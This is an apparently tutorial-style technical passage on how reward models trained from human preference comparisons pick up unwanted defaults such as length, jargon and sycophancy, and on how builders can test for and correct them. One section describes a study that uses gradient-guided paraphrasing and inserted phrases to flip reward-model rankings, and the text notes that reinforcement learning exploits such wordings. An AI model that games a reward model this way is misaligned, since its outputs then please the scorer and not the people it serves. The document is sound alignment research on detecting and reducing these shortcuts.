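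The builder should be careful with features judged irrelevant. A prior that concentrates their weights near zero is normally a soft default. But Merker and colleagues can also tell the person to focus on the poorly taught features, and the learner then assumes that nothing else influenced the answer. This makes the default hard, because no answer can then raise the weight of a feature that the language model wrongly dismissed.

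### When a more complex rule is worth its cost

A neural network has no explicit list of alternatives with prior odds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when its training data will overturn a simple rule. They treat learning as an attempt to record the labels in as few bits as possible. Each candidate rule has a total cost of

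total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of examples. A label costs −log₂ p bits if the rule gave it a probability of p, so better predictions make the labels cheaper to record. The theory predicts that the network will learn the rule with the lowest total cost. A complex rule that predicts better than a simple one has the lower cost once

N > extra bits to describe the complex rule / bits saved per example

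Doing the calculation in bits gives the same result as using odds. Prior odds of 1 to 99 are a deficit of 6.6 bits, and each observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 reduces it by 1.6 bits. Closing the deficit takes 4.2 such observations, so the fifth overturns the default.

To illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers, suppose a rule that uses both correctness and length predicts 90% of the labels and takes 500 more bits to describe than a rule that uses length alone. A rule that is right a fraction a of the time, and gives its predictions that probability, needs −a·log₂ a − (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a) bits per label. The number of labels needed to favor the fuller rule then depends on how well length alone predicts them.

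| Labels that length predicts | Bits per label, length only | Bits per label, fuller rule | Saving per comparison | Comparisons at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.993 | 0.469 | 0.524 | About 955 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.253 | About 1,980 |
| 89% | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.031 | About 16,000 |

A builder can lower the crossover point by adding pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. These pairs make length a worse predictor, so the fuller rule saves more on each comparison. Without such pairs, as in the original five comparisons, the fuller rule saves nothing and there is no crossover.

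The 500-bit figure depends on the learner as well as the rule. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length by training a network on growing samples in which only the relevant feature predicts the label, and adding up the extra loss on new examples before the network has fully learned the rule. By this measure, as in the experiments on GPT-2, a rule is simple if the network learns it quickly. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description length of some complex rules because the network has already learned part of the structure those rules need. Long description lengths might help explain why it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close the gap between reward models with different base models, but nobody has measured description lengths for those models.

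The paper's own evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch to classify whether a handwritten digit in an image was at least 5. In one set-up, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, while its colour did so in 75% of images. Networks with little training data relied on colour, and those with more data relied on shape. Across variations of the task, the predicted dataset sizes at which networks would switch features correlated with the observed sizes at 0.976.

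The switch was more gradual than the theory predicts, because networks near the crossover used both features. It may be even more gradual with preference data, since an answer has many partly informative features that interact. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which comparisons to add than for calculating how many a real reward model needs.

### When more data favours a fragile cue

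The same theory predicts that more data helps only up to a point. Once a network has learned the rule the builder wants, more data can make it worthwhile to learn a more complicated rule that works only on data from the same source.

Marty and colleagues tested this by flipping 15% of the labels, so that the digit's shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two equally common sources, and a colour that meant "5 or more" in one meant "less than 5" in the other. Colour was therefore useless unless the network knew the source. A small watermark identified the source, but each source used 50 different patterns. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on shape. With more data, they learned the watermarks, which would not help with images from a third source.

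Something similar could happen if a builder bought comparisons from two contractors. One contractor's labellers might favour bullet points and the other's plain paragraphs, and small differences in the prompts might reveal which contractor supplied each comparison. A rule that used this information might predict 95% of the labels but take 5,000 more bits to describe than the fuller rule. It would save about 0.18 bits per comparison, so the total description of rule and labels would be shorter after about 27,400 comparisons. The learner would then use length up to about 1,980 comparisons, the fuller rule from there to 27,400, and the contractors' habits after that. Those habits would predict preferences poorly once the prompts came from ordinary users.

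The learner may never use the fuller rule, whatever the size of the dataset. If the contractor rule took only 200 more bits than the fuller rule, it would overtake the length rule after about 1,600 comparisons, before the fuller rule could.

Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can keep a network from learning such fragile cues. But a builder rarely knows what the limit should be, and discarding comparisons also discards evidence about what people want. Removing the differences between the contractors' prompts would be safer. Holding out a random tenth of the comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the contractor rule also predicts the held-out comparisons better.

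### Which assumption should give way

Even when the evidence clearly contradicts the learner's current model, it may not show which part is wrong. Suppose the builder assumes that labellers care only about correctness, that a correct answer is worth 2 more than an incorrect one, and that β is 1. The model then predicts that labellers will choose the correct answer 88% of the time, but they choose it only 70% of the time when it is 60 words shorter than the incorrect one. The builder could explain this by changing the reward, the noise level, the rest of the response model or the assumption that everyone shares one reward function. The table shows how often labellers would choose the correct answer under each revision.

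| Revision | Correct answer shorter | Same length | Correct answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: 60 extra words are worth 1.15 | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| Noise: β is 0.42 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Response model: labellers skim 21% of pairs and pick the longer answer, or guess if there is none | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Population: 24% of labellers care only about length | 70% | 79% | 88% |

All four revisions fit the original observation, but the first rewards the assistant for writing more, while the second and third don't. The fourth requires the builder to decide how to treat a minority with different tastes.

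A builder can compare the revisions by their held-out likelihood, which is the probability each fitted model gives to comparisons it did not train on. Suppose the skimming explanation is true and the correct answer is longer in every held-out pair. Each pair then gives about 0.18 bits of evidence for skimming over noise on average, so about 37 pairs would overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against skimming. The population explanation makes almost the same predictions as skimming for these pairs, so overcoming the same odds in its favour would take about 1,500 pairs.

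Grouping the choices by labeller is a quicker test. If the population explanation is true, about a quarter of the labellers will choose the longer answer most of the time, even when it is wrong. If everyone skims now and then, the wrong choices will be spread across all the labellers.

The pattern of the errors can therefore guide the choice of revision. If the errors vary with the person judging, the builder should consider more than one reward function. If they vary with working conditions, such as time pressure, the response model is more likely to be the problem. If they depend on a feature of the answer, regardless of who is judging or how carefully, the reward may be missing that feature. Assuming more noise should usually be the last revision to try, because lowering β makes almost any surprising choice less surprising and can hide the pattern.

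Held-out likelihood can't distinguish between the explanations if the held-out data contains no pairs on which they differ. It also can't show whether the 1.15 for an extra 60 words is a real preference for detail or a consistent bias, because both explanations predict the same choices, as with planners and rewards in general. The builder then needs other evidence, such as whether labellers stand by their choices after someone has checked the facts for them, and still has to assume that the second judgement is better.

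When no such evidence is available, the builder can choose the assumption that does less harm if it is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a comparison by Milli and Dragan of two ways people give feedback. Some people give it literally, by trying to do the task well, and others pedagogically, by trying to help the learner understand. A learner that mistakes literal feedback for teaching always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake, so assuming feedback is literal is the safer default. The advice to assume a low β when nobody can estimate it is based on a similar asymmetry.

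### Why more data can increase confidence in a wrong answer

The learner's candidate explanations may also all be wrong, which is called misspecification. Suppose labellers reward a confident tone, but the learner's only candidate explanations are "prefer correct" and "prefer long". Each pair in the dataset contains a short, correct answer and a long, incorrect one. Labellers choose the long answer 60% of the time because it more often sounds confident.

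"Prefer long" gives each of these choices a probability of 0.88, and "prefer correct" gives it 0.12. Each choice of a long answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "prefer long" by 7.4, and each choice of a short answer divides them by 7.4. After ten comparisons that split six to four in favour of long answers, the odds are 55 to 1. After a hundred that split sixty to forty, they exceed 10¹⁷ to 1.

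The learner becomes almost certain of "prefer long", even though that hypothesis is wrong. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, and their probabilities must add up to 1 even if none of them is true. With enough data, nearly all the probability goes to the candidate whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from what labellers do, however large that divergence is. More data reduces the error due to chance, but it can't add the true hypothesis to the set of candidates.

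The builder could notice the problem here by checking the predictions, since "prefer long" predicts that labellers will choose the long answer 88% of the time and they do so only 60% of the time. Fitting β removes this discrepancy, because "prefer long" matches the 60% with a β of 0.2, while "prefer correct" fits best with a β of 0. The odds in favour of "prefer long" then grow more slowly, reaching about 7.5 to 1 after 100 comparisons, but they still exceed 500 million to 1 after 1,000. The only remaining sign of the problem is the low value of β.

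### Low rationality as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this sign as a test. Their robot infers the reward and β together. It finds a high β for a reward that explains the person's behaviour well, so if β is low for every reward the robot can represent, the person may be responding to something it can't. The researchers fix the size of the reward weights because behaviour alone determines only the product of the weights and β.

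Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot had features for moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot inferred a high β and the right reward from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it assigned almost equal probability to all the rewards and inferred the lowest values of β.

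A robot that detects this can stop and ask for clarification, or leave its beliefs unchanged. Bobu and colleagues tried the second option with 12 new participants, who pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot estimated β by comparing the force of each push with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. For example, someone straightening a tilted cup may also move the arm slightly towards the table. If the robot's model includes only distance from the table, the push looks like a very inefficient way to lower the arm, so the robot estimates a low β and learns little from the push.

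A robot with a fixed β treated such pushes as instructions about the table. Estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what people wanted when they were correcting something it couldn't represent (p = 0.001), and worked about as well as a fixed β when they were correcting something it could. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β.

The test can miss a problem when an unknown feature is correlated with a known one. In another experiment, the participants started from a different position, and some who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. From at least one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence because other people passed close to the laptop, which broke the correlation.

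A misfit is harder to detect in a flexible learner, because the learner can find some reward that fits almost any small set of choices. Bobu and colleagues expect such learners to need larger and more varied datasets to reveal a misfit. Their method also can't distinguish between a reward missing from the learner's options and a wrong response model, because either can make people look irrational. A large reward model raises both difficulties, but the robot experiments involved only a few features.

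A builder of a language assistant can better interpret a low β by showing labellers some of the same pairs twice. Suppose that in the confident-tone example, labellers repeat their own choices 90% of the time. If all pairs are equally clear, each labeller must be choosing their preferred answer about 95% of the time, so random error alone can't explain why the best available reward predicts only 60% of the choices. The cause could be a missing feature, a bias that labellers apply consistently, or disagreement between labellers. The builder can check for disagreement first by fitting the model to each labeller separately.

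## Testing a trained reward model for unwanted defaults

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. These are normally a random part of the dataset, so they contain the same correlations as the training data. Suppose labellers always choose the correct answer, which is the longer one in 95% of pairs. A model that scores answers only by length gets 95% of the held-out pairs right, and its errors look like ordinary label noise.

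A quick check is to test the reward model on only the held-out pairs in which labellers chose the shorter answer. The length-only model gets all of these wrong. But 1,000 held-out comparisons would contain only about 50 such pairs, and they may be unusual in other ways. For example, most of the questions might have one-word answers. Builders can learn more by constructing diagnostic comparisons.

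### Building the comparisons

The procedure has four steps:

1. List features that the model might reward for their own sake, such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user. Ideas can come from complaints about the assistant or from exhaustive token search.
2. For each feature, rewrite a set of answers so that the feature changes and everything else stays the same.
3. Ask people to choose between the two versions, and compare their choices with the model's.
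4. Where they differ, check whether the training labels favoured the feature.

Suppose a builder takes 100 answers and pads each one to twice its length without adding information. The counts in this table are invented.

| | People prefer padded | People prefer short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers padded | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Model prefers short | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

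The model chooses the padded answer in 60 pairs and people choose it in 35, a gap of 25 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 37 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The builder should also count the pairs on which the model and people disagree, 45 in this case, because the gap alone can hide disagreements. If a model chose the padded answer in 35 pairs, all different from the 35 in which people chose it, there would be no gap, but the model would disagree with people on 70 pairs.

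These counts don't measure the size of the reward differences. Because that size also affects the assistant that reinforcement learning produces, the builder should record how much higher the padded answers score on average.

To find the source of the gap, the builder looks at the training labels. Suppose labellers chose the longer answer in 62% of training pairs. They may have preferred length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more information. Since people in the test mostly rejected padding, the labellers were most likely rewarding information, and the model learned to reward length instead. If labellers had chosen the longer answer only half the time, the most likely source would be the base model or training procedure, and the builder could train another base model on the same labels to check. If people in the test had preferred the padded answers as often as the model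 scored them higher, the preference probably came from the labels. These inferences assume that the people in the test judge answers much as the original labellers did.

### Five surface features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used GPT-4o to write 100 pairs of answers for each feature and collected three human judgements per pair. They then tested four reward models trained on the Skywork comparisons.

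The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the majority of human judges chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

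Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, even though people in the test disliked jargon. This may be because jargon in ordinary answers comes with other qualities, such as expertise, which the rewriting held fixed. For length, by contrast, the correlation with the labels was about the same in the training sample as in the test, where people preferred the shorter version. This suggests that much of the preference for length came from the learner or its base model.

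The human judgements were noisy. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. If each judge had a 61% chance of preferring the shorter version in every pair, a majority of three would prefer it on 66% of pairs, as in the study, but two such panels would disagree on about 45% of pairs. Some of the 39.4% disagreement may therefore be noise in the human majority. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is better evidence of a wrong default, because noise in individual judgements matters less when the builder averages over many pairs.

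### Edits that change too much

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with a text that contained typos and began with a vowel, which a reward model scored at −7.6. When a language model rewrote the text to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that the reward model penalizes initial vowels, even if the increase came from the fixed typos.

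*RATE* rewrites the text a second time to restore the initial vowel, then compares the two rewritten versions. Neither has typos, and in the example both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. Across several reward models and datasets, comparing two rewrites gave substantially different estimates from comparing the original with one rewrite. In one case, the apparent preference for length seemed to be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

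Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting, but it removes only the changes that both rewrites make. If one instruction adds a second feature and the other removes it, the two features still vary together. In their printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is in ordinary prose, while the vague one sorts its claims under labels such as "Diverse Applications". The reward model scored the vague answer higher, but the structure may have been the reason. A builder can check for this by measuring every listed feature in both versions, then discard pairs in which a second feature changed.

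### Comparing the model before and after training

Instead of rewriting answers, a builder can label the features they already have and measure how each feature affects the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both had trained on the same earlier datasets, but only one had also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, two that the comparisons were meant to teach and 17 that they were not. The researchers then fitted

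reward = constant for the prompt + Σ b(f) · x(f) + error

where x(f) is 1 if the answer has feature f and 0 otherwise. They call b(f) the feature's imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without Anthropic's comparisons and 2.09 in the one trained with them, on a scale where rewards ran from about −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence, which was not a target, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The preference for eloquence was already there before training on Anthropic's comparisons, and that training weakened it. Someone who tested only the later model might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's labellers rewarded eloquence.

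Revel and colleagues also found that the later model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the comparisons, although it had trained on them. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Many of the human labels on the pairs that both got wrong may be mistakes. The reward models and GPT-4 Turbo may also share a default that people don't have, in which case using one language model to audit another would hide the problem. Asking people to judge a sample of those pairs again would help distinguish between the two explanations.

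An imprint is weaker evidence than a rewritten pair because it is a correlation. If eloquent answers also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy isn't on the list of features, the imprint for eloquence will include the effect of accuracy. The labels are also uncertain, since some changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody listed

All the tests so far start from a list of features that someone chose. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose the list. The model reads examples without their labels and writes each candidate feature as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a feature if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another.

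A feature can predict the labels without the trained model relying on it, so the method edits the feature out of real examples without changing their meaning and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the ten features that remained, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 10.

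They also ran the discovery stage on the six parts of RewardBench 2.

| Part | What predicted whether an answer was chosen or rejected |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mainly of rejected answers |
| Factuality | Headings |
| Mathematics | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Safety | Refusal language, especially apologies |
| Ties | Length |
| Precise instruction following | Nothing, out of 95 candidates |

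Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on these features, so the table shows only which shortcuts a reward model could learn from the benchmark. Some of the features may not be shortcuts. For example, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

The empty result for precise instruction following could mean that no surface feature predicts the labels there, or that the programs couldn't express the features that do. Tone and topic, for example, are hard to capture in a one-line rule. Discovery alone can't show which explanation is right, so an empty result rules out only the kinds of feature the search could find.

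### Learning from the exceptions

Another way to find an unlisted shortcut is to look for comparisons that the model can predict only after training on them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. They define memorisation as

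average P(labeller's choice), pair in training − average P(labeller's choice), pair not in training

If the models give the labeller's choice a probability of 0.9 when they have trained on the pair and 0.3 when they haven't, memorisation is 0.6. A high value often marks an exception to the rule that the models learned, so what the exceptions have in common is a clue to the rule. In PRISM, the chosen answers in pairs with high memorisation tended to be short, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted the labeller's choice well without training on the pair when the labeller chose a compliant answer, but they had to memorise many of the pairs in which the labeller chose a refusal. Together, these patterns suggest that the models favour long, compliant answers by default.

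The analysis also found traces of how researchers had collected the data. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of the more popular ones. When a labeller preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. In a second dataset, Community, they did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this sampling pattern.

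The evidence about the language models is more convincing than the evidence about recruitment. People in the second wave may have wanted different things from those in the first. If so, the reward models did badly because their training data included too few people like those in the second wave. Collecting more comparisons from them would then help, whereas treating the difference as an artefact would erase a real difference in preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between these users and the rest, but they say their results are associations and don't establish causes. The estimates for unseen pairs are also noisy because each is based on only five models.

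A random split puts answers from all 21 language models in both the training and test data. The builder can instead keep every answer from one language model, or every comparison from one group of users, out of training. A much larger drop in accuracy than under a random split suggests that the reward model relied on something specific to the sources it had seen. This test may not reveal a learned preference for length, because that preference would carry over to a new source.

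### Small changes that reverse a preference

A reward model may also respond to small changes that don't correspond to any feature a person could name. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines an unstable preference as one that reverses when someone rewrites a pair without changing its meaning or which answer people prefer. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and used the model's gradients to find the words that most affected the scores. GPT-4o then replaced those words with close equivalents until the ranking reversed or 15 rounds had passed. They also added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, using five sets of phrases.

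On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B reversed 41.0% of its correct rankings after paraphrasing and 36.0% after the added phrases. Beaver-7B, which its developers had trained for safety, reversed 53.2% and 76.0%. These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording changes a ranking. They still matter for reinforcement learning, which also searches for wordings that score well. An auditor who repeats the test should have people confirm that they still prefer the same answer, especially when one answer now includes a warning that it may be harmful.

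The researchers then looked for signs of these reversals inside the reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished the reversed paraphrases from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy. The same kind of classifier had an accuracy of 50.9%, close to guessing, when it used the internal state directly.

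Part of the 94.6% accuracy probably came from GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%, and with new warning phrases it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The classifier is useful for flagging suspicious inputs similar to those it has seen, but a builder can't assume it will recognise a new kind of manipulation. It also doesn't show what the reward model should have valued in the pair.

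### When people's choices are the wrong target

Comparing a model with people assumes that people's choices are the right target. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Three language models used as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. By this measure, only the judges favor sycophancy too much. But a builder may think that an assistant shouldn't flatter people even half the time, and the comparison with people can't show whether the builder is right.

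The target also depends on who the judges are. Most were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. Experts may want a technical term that other readers find off-putting, so different panels could disagree about whether using it is a fault or a strength.

Builders should therefore decide what result they want for each feature before the test. For length, the target might be the rate at which people choose the padded answer after reading both versions carefully. For sycophancy, it might be that praise adds nothing to the reward, whatever people choose. The target should make it possible to detect errors in both directions, since *One Bias After Another* found reward models that had overcorrected for length. If the builder and the labellers disagree about the target,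 more comparisons from the same labellers will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.

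## Correcting a default that has failed

Once a test shows that a reward model favours something people don't value, the builder can change the data, the training or the finished model. Collecting new comparisons takes the most labelling time, but it is the only one of these changes that adds evidence about what people want. To change the training or the finished model, the builder must already know what to remove.

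### Adding comparisons that break the tie

In the five comparisons, the correct answer was always the longer one. The builder can separate correctness from length by adding comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter.

Suppose a dataset has N pairs of the original kind and M diagnostic pairs, and labellers choose the correct answer 88% of the time in both. The original pairs determine the weight on correctness plus the weight on 60 extra words, and the diagnostic pairs determine the difference between these weights. The weight on length is half the gap between those two figures, and its standard error is

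½ · √(1/(0.105·N) + 1/(0.105·M))

where 0.105 is 0.88 × 0.12. With 5,000 original pairs and 50 diagnostic ones, the standard error is 0.22. Another 5,000 original pairs leave it at 0.22, while another 150 diagnostic pairs halve it to 0.11.

A builder can collect such pairs by searching for questions with short correct answers, or generate them by having a language model pad, shorten or reformat existing answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with most people on 39.4% of pairs. After they fine-tuned the models on generated pairs, disagreement fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the unwanted feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

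People should still label the generated pairs. Automatically marking the padded version as worse would take less work, but a learner could fit those labels by preferring short answers everywhere. The set should also include pairs in which the extra length contains something the reader wanted.

Balancing the average length of chosen and rejected answers isn't enough to remove length bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a Skywork dataset in which the chosen answers were about 84 tokens shorter on average than the rejected ones. On RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the model's scores still correlated with answer length at 0.533.

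Deleting suspicious pairs may also make a reward model less accurate. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added false labels to a clean dataset so that about 2% of the pairs rewarded bold text or lists for no reason. An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Deleting the biased pairs brought both rates close to 50%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in all four categories of RewardBench. Such a large drop is surprising for so few pairs, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

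### Penalising a shortcut during training

Li and colleagues propose a method called DIR that keeps every pair and adds a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. For length, each training step works as follows:

1. The reward model reads both answers in each pair, and DIR computes the difference between their internal states.
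2. A small classifier learns to guess from this difference whether the chosen answer is the longer one.
3. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for each pair's own length label, minus its average log-probability for labels taken from the whole batch.
4. The reward model's parameters change to lower the usual loss plus λ times the penalty, which removes the information the classifier was using.

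DIR needs a bias label for every pair. A word count is enough to label length, but for most other features someone has to label the pairs. DIR also can't resolve the five comparisons, because the chosen answer is longer in all of them, so every pair has the same length label and the penalty is zero.

DIR modestly lowered the length correlation on RM-Bench, from 0.533 to 0.468. Training assistants on the corrected reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% in the starting model to 66.2%, but about 2.6 of those 3.4 points came from a single trivia benchmark. Simply subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each token lowered the average to 61.4%.

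To test sycophancy, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training pairs, usually in the chosen answer. They then added the phrase to the rejected answers in a test set. The model trained with DIR ranked 88.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for the model trained the ordinary way. DIR can therefore make a model ignore a stock phrase, but a stock phrase is much easier to identify than agreement expressed in the assistant's own words. Correcting length and sycophancy together weakened both corrections, and accuracy on the sycophancy test fell to 84.4%.

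Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, present PRISM, which targets several shortcuts at once. Its loss is

−log σ(gap − λ₁·K) + λ₂ · Σ (correlation between reward and shortcut j)²

where gap is the chosen answer's lead. K runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two answers are in their shortcut features, so it is 1 when they have the same length, tone and so on. Subtracting it makes training aim for a slightly larger gap on pairs whose labels the shortcuts can't explain. The effect is small. Even with λ₁ at 0.1, the highest value the researchers used, a pair with a gap of 2 and a K of 1 changes the model only about 9% more than it otherwise would. The sum in the formula penalises any correlation, within a batch of answers, between the rewards and each listed shortcut.

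PRISM therefore needs a list of shortcuts and a way to score each one. Ye and colleagues counted characters, measured the variety of the vocabulary, and had GPT-4o rate features such as sycophancy. PRISM's average accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench, the correlations between its rewards and length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. But in the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9% and the best competing model 53.0%. The competing models had different training data, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result shows that a near-zero correlation doesn't guarantee resistance to style.

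Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change how much each pair counts in training. Before training starts, fixed rules create edited versions of each chosen answer that keep its content but neutralise surface features such as formatting or stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions against the rejected answer. Then

sensitivity = average change in the gap + μ · share of edits that reverse the ranking

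weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 2, and two edits reduce the lead to 1.7 and 1.5. The average change is 0.4, so the pair's weight is 0.6. If the edits reduced the lead to 0.5 and −0.2, the average change would exceed 1 and the weight would fall to the minimum of 0.1.

DynaCF needs editing rules that preserve meaning, but no bias labels. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, and on its hard part from 41.3% to 50.0%. With Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.2%, although the score on RewardBench 2 barely changed (67.9% to 68.0%). When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, below ordinary training, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts it would later use.

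Reweighting can't supply missing evidence either. If a model relied on length in all five comparisons, shortening the chosen answers would reduce the weight of all five, and they still wouldn't separate a preference for correctness from a preference for length. DynaCF could also reduce the weight of useful pairs, such as one where the user asked for a bulleted list.

| Method | What it acts on | What the builder must supply | Change in the reward model |
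|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | Information about the bias in the internal state | A bias label for every pair | Length correlation 0.533 to 0.468 |
| PRISM | Correlation between rewards and listed shortcuts | A list of shortcuts and a scorer for each | RewardBench 84.7% to 87.8% |
| DynaCF | Pairs whose score gap depends on surface features | Editing rules that preserve meaning | RM-Bench 69.0% to 73.1% (4B), 72.2% to 74.2% (8B) |

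The experiments used different data and tests, so the methods can't be ranked by these figures. DynaCF is the most practical choice when the builder can edit a feature out but can't measure it reliably. DIR and PRISM suit features that are easy to measure.

### Removing a direction from a finished model

Someone who downloads a reward model may be unable to retrain it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a less demanding correction on five published models. Three are Skywork models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are an AllenAI model built on Llama 3.1 8B and a much older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

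The correction starts with two sets of examples that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as long and short correct answers to the same questions. The researchers recorded the model's final internal state h for each example and computed a difference-of-means probe:

p = (mean of h for long answers − mean of h for short answers), scaled to length 1

They then subtracted the part of every internal state that lies along the probe:

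h_new = h − α · (p·h) · p

With α = 1, this removes that part completely. For example, if h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p·h is 2 and h_new is (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with p is zero. The scoring head then takes h_new as input instead of h. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and needs only a few hundred examples for most features.

For length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

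| Reward model | Short correct answer, before → after | Long correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance on short answers and got the long ones right only because it was biased toward longer answers. The four newer models were biased toward shorter ones. Removing the probe brought accuracy on short and long answers closer together in every model, although only slightly in the last one.

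The correction also worked on other material. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models it rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model, because the probe raised the scores of long answers that these models had undervalued in the mathematics test. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 2.2 points. The researchers treated any loss below 5 points as acceptable, which is lenient because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

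The researchers also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. The share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

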